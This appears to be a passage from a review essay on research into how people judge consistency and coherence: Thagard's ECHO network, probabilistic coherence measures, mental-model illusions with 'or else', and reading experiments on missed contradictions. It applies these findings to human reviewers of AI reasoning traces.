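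In Thagard's proportions, each supporting link has a weight of 4 and each conflicting link a weight of 6, so the links in this example total 26. Accepting both observations and the network failure, and rejecting the database failure, satisfies links with a total weight of 22. Accepting everything scores 20, because it leaves the conflicting link unsatisfied. Accepting both observations but blaming only the database scores 18.

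Thagard's program, ECHO, looks for the best verdict without going through every combination. It gives each proposition an activation between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted), starting at 0, and updates all of them together in cycles. The input to a proposition is the sum, over its links, of the link's weight times the activation at the other end. When the input is positive, the rule is:

new activation = 0.95 × old activation + input × (1 − old activation)

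When the input is negative, the last bracket becomes (old activation + 1). With Thagard's default weights of 0.04 and −0.06, only the observations move on the first cycle, to 0.04 each. On the second, the network failure receives 0.04 × 0.04 from each observation, or 0.0032 in total, and the database failure receives half as much. The network then develops like this:

| Cycle | Phones dead | Website down | Network failed | Database failed |
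|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Settled | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 | −0.17 |

The database-failure hypothesis rises at first because it explains why the website is down, but the network-failure hypothesis rises faster and eventually pushes it below zero. Rejecting a hypothesis also affects how strongly the evidence is accepted. The observation about the website ends slightly lower than the one about the phones, even though it has two possible explanations, because it is linked to the rejected hypothesis.

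The order of propositions matters if people evaluate them one at a time. Suppose somebody learns that the website is down, accepts the database explanation, then rejects the network explanation because the two compete. When they learn about the phones, they keep a verdict that scores 18 unless they revise it. Thagard and Verbeurgt suggest that limited attention and memory may lead people to work this way, but say that experiments are needed to test this. A reviewer who reads a trace from top to bottom gets the hypotheses in whatever order the AI system wrote them.

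Claims can also be highly coherent but inconsistent. In an inconsistent version of the loop of fifty sensors, for example, a reader can satisfy 49 of the 50 links, or 98% of the maximum, even though the claims can't all be true. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that finding the most coherent verdict is as hard in the worst case as the satisfiability problem, but they also describe a method that guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible weight. This approximation is useful for finding a good overall explanation, but not for deciding whether a proof contains a contradiction.

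### How people change the evidence to fit

The clearest evidence that people's beliefs settle in this way comes from a mock trial. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (Holyoak and Simon, 1999), 54 students judged a libel case. An investor, Smith, had posted a negative message about a software company, Quest, which then went bankrupt. The two sides disagreed on six points, including Smith's motive and whether the internet is more like a newspaper (which libel law covers) or a telephone system (which it doesn't).

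The students rated similar arguments in isolation before they heard about the case, and rated the arguments again after giving a verdict. The main analysis covers 48 students, who split 26 to 22 in Quest's favour. Three quarters of them nevertheless rated their confidence 4 or 5 on a five-point scale.

On a scale from −5 (against Quest) to 5 (for Quest), the two groups started close together, at 0.37 and −0.20, and ended at 1.42 and −1.56, although they had learned no new facts about the internet. Students who favoured one side on one point now tended to favour it on the others. Of the 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict, two were significantly positive at the start and 20 at the end. At first, students who liked the newspaper analogy were, if anything, slightly more inclined to like the telephone analogy too. By the end, the correlation between the two was −0.65.

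The students could have shifted their ratings to justify a verdict they had already reached. To test this, Holyoak and Simon told some of them to wait for another judge's ruling, and asked for their leanings and ratings in the meantime. The ratings had already shifted. Six of these 30 students later changed sides, which suggests that a leaning was not always a final decision. In a small follow-up, students tried to recall their original ratings two weeks later. Those who had sided with Smith recalled an average of −1.32, but their actual average had been −0.30. Quest's supporters recalled theirs accurately, and the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

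The shifts in ratings do not seem limited to evenly balanced cases. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports similar patterns when the researchers varied the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof, and among people with different attitudes. When participants changed their minds about the verdict, their evaluations of the facts also changed. *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* (Simon and Read, 2023) proposes coherence-based reasoning as a common framework for biases that psychologists have tended to explain separately.

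If reviewers behave in the same way, their ratings of individual steps are not independent evidence about a trace. A reviewer who has begun to believe the AI system's answer may rate a weak step as stronger than they would if they saw it alone, and may discount a step that conflicts with the answer. Researchers could test this by having some reviewers rate steps out of context, as Holyoak and Simon did with arguments. However, the students in their study were weighing points on which reasonable people differ, and a wrong unit or a false equation leaves less room for reinterpretation.

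### Measuring fit with probabilities

Philosophers have also tried to express coherence as a number. Shogenji's measure compares how often propositions are true together with how often they would be if they were unrelated:

coherence of A and B = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

A value of 1 means the propositions are independent, a value above 1 means each makes the other more likely, and a value below 1 means each makes the other less likely. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 0.5. If they were independent, they would both be true with probability 0.25. If they are both true with probability 0.4 instead, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.25 = 1.6. If they are inconsistent, they cannot both be true, so the ratio is 0. For three propositions, *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence* divides the probability that all three are true by the product of their separate probabilities.

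(The term "coherence" has another meaning in research on probability. Cruz (2022), in *Measuring coherence in reasoning*, uses it for a generalisation of consistency from truth values to numbers. Somebody who thinks "A and B" more probable than A alone is incoherent in that sense.)

Other measures of coherence can rank cases in the opposite order to Shogenji's ratio. Suppose a murder has ten million suspects, of whom 1,059 are Japanese, 1,059 own a samurai sword and 9 fit both descriptions. The ratio for "the murderer is Japanese" and "the murderer owns a samurai sword" is about 80. If there are instead 100 suspects, of whom 10 are Japanese, 10 own a samurai sword and 9 fit both descriptions, the ratio is only 9, although nearly every Japanese suspect owns a sword. A measure by William Roche gives the second case the higher score. For a pair of propositions, it averages the probability of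 each given the other, which comes to 0.0085 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

*Probabilistic coherence measures* (Koscholke and Jekel, 2016) compared such measures with the judgements of 57 people. In most of the ten cases, participants read two sets of statements and said which set fitted together better, or whether they fitted equally well. Guessing would predict a third of these choices, and the measures predicted between 31% and 60%. Participants also rated how well each set fitted together. Roche's measure matched these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.84 between its predictions and the average ratings.

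Participants disagreed a good deal, though, which the averages don't show. When they ranked five pairs of statements about the location of a body, about a third gave an order that matched none of the measures, even when Koscholke and Jekel allowed for small swaps. Participants also had the relevant numbers in front of them, which reviewers of AI reasoning seldom do.

Roche's measure, which best predicts people's ratings of fit, can score an inconsistent set of statements above a consistent one. Suppose exactly one of eight suspects committed a robbery. One witness says that it was suspect 1 or 2, another that it was 2 or 3, and a third that it was 1 or 3. As in the outage diagnosis, any two of the statements can be true together, but not all three. Shogenji's ratio for the set is 0, but Roche's measure is 0.25 because it averages over parts of the set and the pairs overlap. In the case of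 the missing body, Roche's measure is only 0.03 for two statements that can both be true but overlap in just one square of the map. Koscholke and Jekel left the robbery case out of their analysis because most of the measures have no defined value for it, so the correlation of 0.84 doesn't show how people rate sets of this kind.

The results also do not extend to long arguments. *Why Coherence Matters* points out that the standard test cases mostly contain two or three propositions, because reliable intuitions about larger sets are hard to form. People are also unlikely to calculate anything like these measures. When Thagard wrote, ECHO's largest network covered the dispute between Copernicus and Ptolemy in 143 propositions, and he calculated that a probabilistic version would need 45,348 conditional probabilities.

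### Where the predictions differ, and where they agree

| Assertions | Mental-model theory | Heuristic and coherence theories |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated but jointly possible | A quick, correct "consistent" | Little sense of fit, so more people wrongly object |
| Impossible but plausible and well connected | Errors if people's models omit the detail that conflicts | More errors the more plausible or connected the text is |
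| Abstract puzzles, such as those about cards | Errors where people need to represent what is false, and few errors elsewhere | No clear reason for one puzzle to be harder than a similar one |
| Inconsistent, but with no conflicting pair | People can find the conflict by going through the possibilities | Links between pairs of assertions don't reveal the conflict |

The abstract puzzles are the best evidence for the mental-model theory here, because nobody has prior beliefs about whether a hand of cards contains an ace, and the statements don't form a story. A fluency theorist would have to show that the misleading puzzles are easier to read than similar puzzles that people get right.

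The mock trial results favour constraint satisfaction over the mental-model theory, which does not explain why people's opinion of a newspaper analogy should change along with their opinion of someone's motive.

A conflict among three assertions is a less decisive test of coherence theories than it looks. Their defenders could say that a reader of the outage diagnosis first infers that the network failed, which directly conflicts with the step that rules the network out. But this explanation depends on the reader making that inference, and the theories don't predict when readers will.

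The theories also imply different remedies. If belief bias is the problem, it should help to hide the AI system's final answer until the reviewer has judged the steps. Hiding the answer would do little against an illusion of consistency, for which reminding reviewers to consider what is false should help more. If coherence shifts are the problem, it should help if reviewers record their judgement of each step before they start to lean towards a verdict, which may happen early.

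The theories make similar predictions for much of what reviewers read. All of them allow background knowledge to affect the judgement and can explain why a reader accepts a plausible argument with a hidden flaw. They can also be combined. Some mental-model theorists propose that people stop looking for alternative models when the first one supports a conclusion they believe, and keep looking when it doesn't. *Necessity, possibility and belief* (2001) found that people accepted believable conclusions more often than unbelievable ones, and that the effect of belief depended on the logical form of the problem. It discusses both results in relation to such accounts. So if a reviewer approves a flawed but plausible diagnosis, we can't tell from the approval alone whether they searched for a consistent situation and stopped too soon or never searched at all.

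## Laboratory experiments with small sets of assertions

Psychologists have tested judgements of consistency by showing people two or three assertions and asking whether they can all be true at once. Supporters of the mental-model theory ran most of these experiments, and they chose puzzles on which the theory makes a clear prediction. Some of their results would also occur if people were using a simpler rule of thumb.

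### When the first model fits

In one of the two studies in *Illusions in reasoning about consistency* (2000), Johnson-Laird and colleagues asked 522 of the best high-school graduates in Italy to judge whether sets of assertions were consistent. Eight sets were built from "if" and eight from "or", like the two descriptions of fruit on a table. Only the "if" sets fit the first model that the theory predicts people will build. They reported that accuracy was 15 points higher on the "if" sets. Participants also did somewhat better on consistent sets than on inconsistent ones, as the theory predicts.

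Because "if" and "or" could differ in difficulty for other reasons, Legrenzi, Girotto and Johnson-Laird, in *Models of Consistency* (2003), used the same connectives throughout and described a single object. In one description, a chair is saleable exactly when it is elegant, and elegant exactly when it is stable. The last assertion is that it is saleable or stable, or both. People first imagine a chair with all three properties, which fits every assertion. In the harder version, the chair is unsaleable exactly when it is inelegant, and inelegant exactly when it is unstable. This means the same thing, but people first imagine a chair with none of the properties, which the last assertion rules out. Anyone who answered "consistent" also had to describe the chair, to guard against lucky guesses.

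Participants were right 97% of the time when the first model fitted (the easy version) and 39% when it didn't (the hard version), although the wording differed only slightly. The last assertion in the easy version repeats words from the first two, while in the hard version it uses their opposites. Someone who only checked whether the words matched would therefore accept the easy version and reject the hard one. The researchers balanced the number of negative words across the two kinds of problem, but that doesn't rule out matching.

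### Actors, waiters and singers

Model theorists later ran three experiments with assertions about groups, like those in the earlier example of the actors, waiters and singers. The participants had no training in logic and worked online for a small fee. They read the first two assertions, pressed a key that removed them from the screen, and then saw the third assertion and the question.

The first experiment, with 25 people, varied how many of the eight possible kinds of person the assertions allowed. Accuracy on consistent sets averaged 97% when the assertions allowed all eight kinds, 73% for six and 38% for five. All these sets required an alternative to the preferred model, so people can be accurate even when they need an alternative. The researchers excluded six people who seemed to be guessing. Most of the published percentages for single problems could not have come from the remaining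 19 people, but all of them would fit a sample of 26, so the exclusions may not have affected these figures.

The second experiment compared six pairs of consistent sets, again with 25 people. Both sets in a pair began with the same two assertions, but the third assertion fitted the preferred model in only one of them. People were right 95% of the time when it fitted and 65% when it didn't. Correct answers took a median of 13.2 seconds when it fitted and 15.5 when it didn't.

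The third experiment tested edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the preferred model into one in which all the assertions are true. There were 26 participants, and the researchers excluded five who performed below chance. Of the 60 sets, 44 were consistent. Accuracy on these fell as edit distance rose, with a rank correlation of −0.57. The correlation was −0.68 when the models took into account that, in conversation, "some actors are not waiters" suggests that some are. But correct answers did not take longer at greater distances, which is odd if people reach a distant model by making more changes.

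There is a simpler explanation for much of this, which is that people are suspicious of sweeping claims. In the first experiment, the easiest sets contained no assertion with "all" or "none", the middle group contained one, and the hardest contained two. In the second, five of the six easy sets ended with an assertion about "some" and five of the six hard ones ended with "all" or "none". The one hard set that ended with "some" was hardly hard at all, with 92% correct. The third experiment shows a similar pattern if one averages the published figures for individual sets:

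| Third assertion begins with | Preferred model fits | 2 or 3 edits | 4 or more edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" | 93% (11 sets) | 81% (11 sets) | no sets |
| "All" or "None" | 75% (6 sets) | 33% (3 sets) | 37% (13 sets) |

Every set that needed four or more edits ended with a sweeping claim, so the correlation with edit distance partly reflects the difference between the two rows. The preferred model still seems to matter, because accuracy in each row is highest when that model fits the assertions. There is little sign that further edits lower accuracy more.

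A model theorist could reply that sweeping claims are hard because they require more changes to the model. Inconsistent sets would help separate the two explanations, because someone who was merely suspicious of "all" and "none" would tend to accept an impossible set that ended with "some". The experiments included such sets, but the published percentages cover only the consistent ones.

### Illusions, and a faulty answer key

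The theory more distinctively predicts that people will make errors when they need to represent what is false. The second study from 2000 included two assertions about what is on a table. The first is that there is a pin or a bolt (or both), or else there is a bolt and a nail. The second is that there is a bolt and a nail. Most people wrongly said that both assertions could be true. A bolt and a nail would make both halves of the first assertion true, but "or else" allows only one half to be true.

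Legrenzi, Girotto and Johnson-Laird compared six kinds of predicted illusion with six kinds of control problem, on which people should do well even if they ignore what is false. Participants answered 27% of the illusions and 86% of the controls correctly, and only 11 of the 459 participants went against this trend. In their third experiment, the illusions matched the models that people should build according to the theory, even when those models were wrong.

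Johnson-Laird, Lotstein and Byrne (2012), in *The consistency of disjunctive assertions*, found an even simpler illusion:

- Either there is a pie or else there is a cake.
- Either there isn't a pie or else there is a cake.

These assertions are inconsistent, because the first is true only if exactly one of the two desserts is there, and the second only if both are there or neither is. They appear consistent because a cake seems to satisfy both. People make the same error about places. *Reasoning from connectives and relations between entities* describes a problem in which Ann and Beth are in different places, or else Beth and Cath are. People tended to infer that all three could be in different places, but that would make both halves true when only one can be.

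All three examples become consistent if "or else" allows both halves to be true, so participants who read it that way gave the right answer. The control problems don't settle how people read it, since many have the same answer on either reading. The better evidence comes from experiments that state the rule outright. In one, 17 Princeton students had to suppose that one of these assertions was true and the other false:

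- You have the blue candies and the red candies.
- You have the red candies or the orange candies, but not both.

They could not have only the blue and the red, because both assertions would then be true. Nobody in the group that received no help got this right. Across all the problems, the students were right on 19% of the illusions and 95% of the controls. They were about as confident on the illusions as on the controls, so asking reviewers how sure they are may not reveal this kind of mistake.

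In *Illusions of consistency in quantified assertions*, Kunze, Khemlani and colleagues (2010) combined "or else" and "if and only if" with "all", "some" and "none". They gave 18 pairs of assertions to 28 people recruited online. By their scoring, participants were right on 29% of the illusions and 80% of the controls, and 24 of the 28 did worse on the illusions. Accuracy was 7% on illusions of consistency, which would make these the most compelling illusions.

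But the 7% comes from three problems, and the answer key is wrong for two of them. One is equivalent to this pair:

- Every artist is a barber, or else some barbers are artists.
- Every barber is an artist.

All 28 participants were right to accept this pair as consistent, but Kunze and colleagues count it as inconsistent and marked them wrong. Suppose two people are both artists and barbers, and a third is only an artist. Not all of the artists are barbers, but some of the barbers are artists, so exactly one half of the first assertion is true. The second assertion is also true. The published explanation relies on a model that also contains a barber who is not an artist, but the assertions don't require such a person.

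The same three people show that the second problem is consistent too. The third problem is logically inconsistent, but it becomes consistent if "some of the artists are not barbers" implies that some of them are barbers.

This experiment provides little evidence for illusions of consistency. It also suggests, though from only one case, that expertise doesn't prevent the error described by the mental-model theory. Researchers who study consistency considered too few models and rejected a consistent pair, even though the pair was only two short sentences.

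The results for illusions of inconsistency are more solid, because those pairs really are consistent. One pair consists of "every artist is a barber if and only if every barber is an artist" and "no artist is a barber." If the two groups don't overlap, both halves of the first assertion are false, so the whole assertion is true. On "if and only if" pairs like this, participants were right 43% of the time, compared with 80% on the controls. With "or else", the figures were 36% and 85%. A reviewer who made this mistake would report a contradiction in an AI system's reasoning where there is none.

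### Could people just be matching words?

In many illusions of consistency, the second assertion repeats part of the first. For example, "a bolt and a nail" appears word for word in both assertions about the table. A heuristic theorist could say that the repetition makes the second assertion easier to read, or that people accept whatever they have already seen. Either account would explain the result without mental models.

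But repetition can't explain all the answers. In another of the candy problems, one or both assertions were true. When asked whether they could have only the red and the orange candies, 80% of one group and 93% of the other correctly said no. The second assertion mentions exactly those two colours, so they had taken in its words "but not both". People can evidently keep track of what one assertion rules out and still fail to consider that a whole assertion is false.

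Small changes in wording also have effects that repetition doesn't predict. *Illusory inferences in conditional expressions* (Espino, Orenes and Moreno-Ríos, 2024) discusses a robber who tells a cashier that only one of two threats is true: that he will kill the cashier if the cashier conceals the safe's combination, and that he will kill the cashier if the cashier doesn't. Most people conclude that the cashier will die. In textbook logic, the cashier will live, for the same reason that there can't be a king in the earlier problem about the jack.

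In three experiments, participants concluded from "if" that the victim would die, but from "only if" that the victim may or may not die. The two wordings are equivalent in textbook logic and repeat the same outcome. The mental-model theory predicts this difference because "only if" should bring two possibilities to mind at once. The theory also predicts that "if and only if" should produce the same answer as "if", but participants were split about evenly between the two conclusions.

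Participants in these experiments had to say what follows from the statements. Whether their answer to the "if" version is an error again depends on what "if" means. On the suppositional account, people who suppose that the cashier conceals the combination consider only the first threat. They conclude that he will die either way, and on this account that conclusion isn't an illusion. Espino and colleagues note that supporters of the account have made no explicit prediction about "only if".

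### Getting people to consider what is false

Several experiments have tried to reduce the illusions. Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird found that people still neglected falsity when the heading stated the rule, "One of the premises is true and one is false". Reminding people to check their conclusions against the rule did help. *Illusions in quantified reasoning* reports a larger effect from more detailed instructions. When participants worked out the case in which the first premise was true and the second false, and then the reverse, the difference between illusions and controls disappeared.

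Halfway through the candy experiment, one group received a reminder, with a worked example, to choose an answer and then check whether it preserved the relationship between the assertions. The other group completed an unrelated survey.

| | Illusions, first half | Illusions, second half | Controls, first half | Controls, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With instructions | 13% | 38% | 96% | 88% |
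| Without instructions | 16% | 8% | 92% | 100% |

The instructions helped, but people still got most of the illusions wrong. In an earlier online version of the experiment, the instructions had not helped, and the researchers suspected that participants had not followed them closely. If so, adding a check to reviewers' guidelines may achieve little unless someone makes sure that reviewers carry it out.

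Another approach is to ask a question that requires people to combine the assertions. In one experiment, 41 people from the Princeton community were told that exactly one of two statements about a meal was true. One was that the meal included meat and salad, and the other was that it included salad or else vegetables. When asked whether the meal could include all three, many people wrongly said no. A second version defined an entrée as meat and vegetables and asked whether an entrée was possible. Accuracy on problems of this kind was 61% with the first version and 78% with the second, compared with 50% for guessing.

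The researchers argued that the definition made people consider both statements together. But the second question is also easier because meat and vegetables are possible with or without salad, whereas only one meal contains all three. The extra step also failed to help in problems about who stood in front of whom, where accuracy fell from 61% to 52%, though this difference was not statistically reliable. So it is hard to say how much an extra inference helps, and working through each true-or-false case has better support.

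That method is practical for someone reviewing an AI system's reasoning when the trace includes a claim that exactly one of two explanations is correct. The reviewer can assume the first is true and the second false, work out what follows, and then do the reverse. A trace with ten such choices would have 1,024 combinations to check.

### What the puzzles leave out

The main advantage of these experiments is that researchers can change one assertion, leave the others alone and see how accuracy changes. With so few assertions, anyone can also check the answer key and find mistakes like those in the artist problems. Few studies of long AI traces allow this.

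These experiments are limited by their small tasks. Participants judged two or three assertions, usually about objects or occupations, such as candies or barbers, that gave them no reason to prefer one answer. The tasks also don't test the effect of explanations, which AI traces often give for their own results. According to *Explanatory reasoning*, people may overlook an inconsistency when a plausible explanation is available, whether or not it is true.

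The experimental tasks were in some ways harder than a review. In the experiments on actors and waiters, the first two assertions disappeared before people saw the third, but a reviewer can scroll back. Expert knowledge also couldn't help with the puzzles. The participants were untrained in logic, but they included Princeton students and some of Italy's best school graduates, so general academic ability doesn't seem to be enough to avoid the illusions.

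Other features made the laboratory task easier than reviewing an AI system's reasoning. The experimenters had already picked out the relevant assertions, while a reviewer may have to find three conflicting sentences among hundreds. Participants also knew they were judging only consistency, and every question reminded them. A reviewer who is also checking facts, calculations and whether the answer is useful may never ask whether steps 4, 9 and 15 can all be true.

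## Reading experiments: how people miss contradictions in longer texts

Readers of ordinary prose, unlike people solving the puzzles, have to check for consistency without being asked. Psychologists use the term "comprehension monitoring" for the checks that readers make on their own understanding as they read. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested it by putting contradictions into essays and stories. Readers miss many of them, including some between neighbouring sentences.

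### The illusion of knowing

In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) introduced the title phrase for cases where a reader misses a contradiction but still reports understanding the text well. They first saw this in two unpublished pilot studies. In one, 24 people read a 1,600-word introduction to size constancy (the reason a person walking away doesn't seem to shrink). A sentence near the end contradicted something the earlier text implied but never stated. Of these readers, 92% were fairly or very certain that they understood the passage containing that sentence.

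In the second pilot, readers were warned that some versions of the text were hard to understand, and were asked to rate each passage in relation to what came before. Confidence in the contradictory passage was 95%, and in interviews nobody said they had noticed the contradiction and kept quiet. However, only 47% had felt confident about an earlier passage in the middle of the text, so many readers may not have understood the text well enough to notice the contradiction.

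The researchers made the task much easier in the main experiment. They told 94 psychology students to search for contradictions and showed them two examples first. Students could take as long as they liked and look back at any time. Each contradiction was between the last two sentences of a text. To get credit, students had to write down both sentence numbers and explain the conflict. Half the students read one-paragraph texts, and the other half read the same paragraphs with two introductory paragraphs in front.

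The final sentence came in two versions, both of which contradicted the earlier text. A text about politics, for example, described frequent swings in voters' preferences. One version of its last sentence treated stability as what Glenberg and colleagues call "given" information, referring to "this stability" as if the text had already established it. The other version presented stability as a new conclusion at the end of a short argument.

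| | Contradiction presented as given | Contradiction presented as new |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 5 of 47 missed (3 confidently) | 15 of 47 missed (7 confidently) |
| Three paragraphs | 17 of 47 missed (11 confidently) | 29 of 47 missed (24 confidently) |

The highest failure rate given in the paper's discussion is 51%, but that counts only confident misses, where the student rated their understanding 3 or 4 out of 4. The rate for all misses is 62%.

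Confidence was a poor guide to success. Students gave a high rating in 80% of the cases where they found the contradiction and in 68% of the cases where they missed it. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers assume by default that they understand, and keep assuming it until something goes wrong, such as an unfamiliar technical term. This takes almost no effort, but a contradiction that causes no noticeable difficulty leaves the reader's confidence intact. (Processing fluency would be another explanation.)

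The effect of length is surprising because the extra paragraphs didn't move the conflicting sentences further apart. Glenberg and colleagues argue that readers of a longer text have more earlier ideas to connect the last sentence to, so they are less likely to connect it to the sentence just before. Students may also have paid less attention to each sentence because they had more to search. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Students wrongly reported contradictions in 30% of the longer consistent texts, compared with 17% of the shorter ones, which counts against the idea that longer texts made them more cautious about reporting contradictions.

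The misses also did not seem to come from a few careless students. If they had, most students would have missed both contradictions or neither, but the misses were spread about as evenly as chance would produce. With only two contradictions per student, this is a weak test, but it offers no evidence that picking careful reviewers would solve the problem.

The difference between given and new information is harder to trust, because the "new" versions also contain weaker contradictions. The proposed explanation is that readers match given information against what they already know from the text, and simply add new information. In a text about the Black Death, landlords are left with far fewer serfs. The "new" ending adds that the disease broke the bond between serfs and lords, created a class of mobile workers and so increased the number of available workers. Both can be true if landlords had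 fewer serfs but more people were free to work for hire. Similarly, in the text about devaluation, lower prices can raise foreign demand for exports while slow deliveries limit it. Some of the students counted as missing these contradictions may have been right that the texts were consistent.

Singer, Solar and Spear (2017), in *Validating presupposed versus focused text information*, start from nearly the opposite concern, that readers may not check an idea that a sentence takes for granted. The safest result from the 1982 experiment is therefore the rise in misses from 11% to 36% with two more paragraphs, shown in the left-hand column of the table, where the contradictions are clear.

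### Remembering both statements is not enough

In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, José Otero and Walter Kintsch had people read brief paragraphs that contained contradictory statements, and later tested their recall. Many readers didn't notice the contradictions, and those readers often recalled only one of the two statements, or neither, or they recalled both and explained the conflict away.

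Otero and Kintsch simulated these results with Kintsch's construction-integration model. According to the model, as Richter and Singer (2017) describe it, reading a sentence first activates a collection of ideas, some of them irrelevant. Activation then builds up in the ideas that are most closely connected to one another, and the rest fade. Only a few ideas stay in working memory for the next part of the text. This resembles Thagard's network, in which the better-connected hypothesis about the outage pushed its rival's activation below zero. To reproduce the missed contradictions, Otero and Kintsch assumed that these readers comprehended normally except that they believed too strongly in their overall interpretation of the text or in what they had thought beforehand. A reviewer who has settled on "the database failed" might miss a contradictory statement in the same way.

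The recall test can't show whether poor recall is a cause or a result of missing a contradiction, though, because noticing one probably makes both statements more memorable.

Research with children suggests that forgetting only partly explains why people miss contradictions. In *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, even 12-year-olds accepted a sizeable proportion of essays with seemingly obvious inconsistencies, although they remembered the information when asked, could draw the necessary inferences and were generally willing to question what they read. *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text?* distinguishes between not having both statements in memory and having both but never comparing them. Adults can also fail to compare statements that are available to them, like the students in the 1982 experiment, who had both sentences in front of them.

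Anne Cook and Edward O'Brien's RI-Val model describes when a comparison takes place, using three overlapping processes. In the first, resonance, the current sentence automatically reactivates related material from earlier in the text and from general knowledge. In the second, integration, the reader links the sentence to whatever is now active. The third, validation, checks whether those links make sense. A reader can notice a conflict with an earlier statement only if that statement becomes active again.

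Readers are more likely to recall an earlier statement when it shares words and ideas with the one they are reading. Suppose an AI system writes in step 3 of a trace that the storage server was down from 2:00 to 3:00, and in step 40 that host-7 wrote a log file at 2:25. If host-7 is the storage server, the two statements can't both be true. But they share almost no words, so a reviewer who would spot the problem at once if the steps were side by side may not think of step 3 when reading step 40.

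Distance makes reactivation less likely. *Online inference making and comprehension monitoring in children during reading* notes that monitoring is harder when the inconsistent pieces of information are not adjacent. Johnson-Laird and colleagues give a literary example. Robinson Crusoe takes off his clothes, swims out to the wreck and fills his pockets with biscuits, and with enough text in between, no one notices. Someone who does notice can also repair the conflict easily, by assuming that he kept his breeches on. (He did, as he explains soon afterwards.)

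### When reading slows but the reader reports nothing

Researchers can also look for signs that readers have registered a conflict, without asking them about it. In the usual method, people read one sentence at a time, pressing a key to see the next. They take longer to read a sentence that conflicts with the earlier text, such as one in which a character described as a strict vegetarian orders a cheeseburger. This slowing is called the consistency effect, and many psychologists take it as evidence that people validate a text as they read it. Wertgen (2022) describes validation as a passive process in which readers implicitly judge how plausible new information is by checking it against their world knowledge, their prior beliefs and the context.

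Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit (2023), in *Text validation*, ran three experiments on the discrepancy between the idea that readers validate everything and the many inconsistencies they miss. In the first, people read inconsistent sentences, and the sentences right after them, more slowly. In the second, participants judged whether the same kind of sentence was consistent with the story, and overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies. In the third, the researchers turned the sentences into explicit questions, and participants were about as accurate on the inconsistent ones as on the consistent ones. So participants in the second experiment had the information they needed, but many didn't use it.

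Singer and colleagues propose that passive validation can detect an inconsistency without the reader becoming aware of it. That may be right, but these results can be explained without it. The slowing is an average from one experiment, and the judgements come from another. If half the readers noticed an inconsistency and slowed down, while the other half noticed nothing and read at normal speed, the average reading time would still go up. To show that people register conflicts they don't report, researchers need each reader's reading times for the sentences that the same reader later calls consistent.

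The third experiment may be more useful to people who design reviews. Reviewers asked "Is this trace consistent?" have to work out what to compare. A specific question, such as "Was the storage server running at 2:25?", directs them to the relevant step, but someone has to know to ask it.

General warnings help less. *Validation of illustrated texts* notes that readers frequently miss inconsistencies even after an explicit warning. It cites work by Erickson and Mattson, who asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Moses is similar enough to Noah that the question seems fine. A reviewer reading an AI trace might miss a wrong drug for the same reason if it comes from the same family as the right one.

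Wertgen and Richter (2020) found that a source's credibility affects how readers validate its information. A reviewer's general opinion of an AI system might therefore influence how they check its reasoning, even before they consciously evaluate any of it.

### The "Hidden conflicts" experiments

Some of Otero and Kintsch's readers remembered both statements and explained the conflict away. In *Hidden conflicts*, Sangeet Khemlani and Johnson-Laird reported five studies testing whether an explanation can itself make an inconsistency harder to notice. Byrne (2012) summarises these studies in *Latest results*.

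The participants read pairs of assertions in which a generalisation conflicted with a particular event. A pair of this type might be:

- If the disk is full, the backup fails.
- Last night the disk was full, but the backup succeeded.

Taken strictly, these can't both be true. But it is easy to think of an explanation, such as the backup program compressing some old files to make room. In the first experiment, people were less likely to recognise an inconsistency after explaining how it could arise. They could detect comparable inconsistencies that they had not explained.

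The second experiment ruled out demand characteristics as the cause. These are cues that suggest to participants what answer the researcher wants. Here, the concern was that people instructed to explain how two assertions fit together might guess that they were supposed to call them consistent.

Experiments 3a and 3b tested whether any extra thought about the assertions would have the same effect. Control groups considered the same kind of material, but they decided which of the events was more surprising, or justified a choice about it. Only the participants who explained the conflict showed the effect. In the last study, each person completed all the conditions, so the result didn't depend on comparing different groups of people.

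Khemlani and Johnson-Laird propose that explaining a conflict changes what the generalisation means to the reader. "If the disk is full, the backup fails" becomes a default rule that allows exceptions. This fits Walsh and Johnson-Laird's earlier finding, in *Changing your mind*, that people's explanations tended to revise the general claim and keep the particular fact. People who explain a conflict add a cause that nobody mentioned and weaken a rule that may cover many other cases, whereas William James held that a rational person changes as few beliefs as possible.

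It is debatable whether the participants made a mistake. If the rule allows exceptions, the two assertions are consistent, and a person who reads it that way correctly answers a slightly different question. In conversation that reading is usually sensible, because few everyday generalisations are strict.

This kind of repair causes trouble when the argument uses the rule again. Suppose the AI system later writes that Tuesday's backup succeeded, so the disk can't have been full on Tuesday. This inference is valid if a full disk always makes the backup fail. If it only usually does, the disk could still have been full. The reviewer resolved the earlier conflict by assuming the weaker rule, but the trace still relies on the stronger one. Unless the reviewer remembers making that assumption, the later step will look fine.

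### When the text supplies its own explanation

Participants in "Hidden conflicts" made up the explanations themselves, whereas AI systems often write them into the text, with phrases such as "this is expected because" or "the apparent discrepancy arises from". A ready-made explanation would probably also make an inconsistency harder to notice, but this is an inference that the experiments did not test.

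*Explanatory reasoning* gives this some support, since its warning about plausible explanations covers any that are available, whether or not the reader thought of them. The 1982 experiment may contain an accidental example. Each "new" ending led up to its contradictory conclusion with a short argument, and students missed 44 of these 94 contradictions, compared with 22 of 94 for the "given" endings. But some of those arguments do reconcile the two sentences, so the comparison can't show that a bad explanation would have hidden the contradictions equally well.

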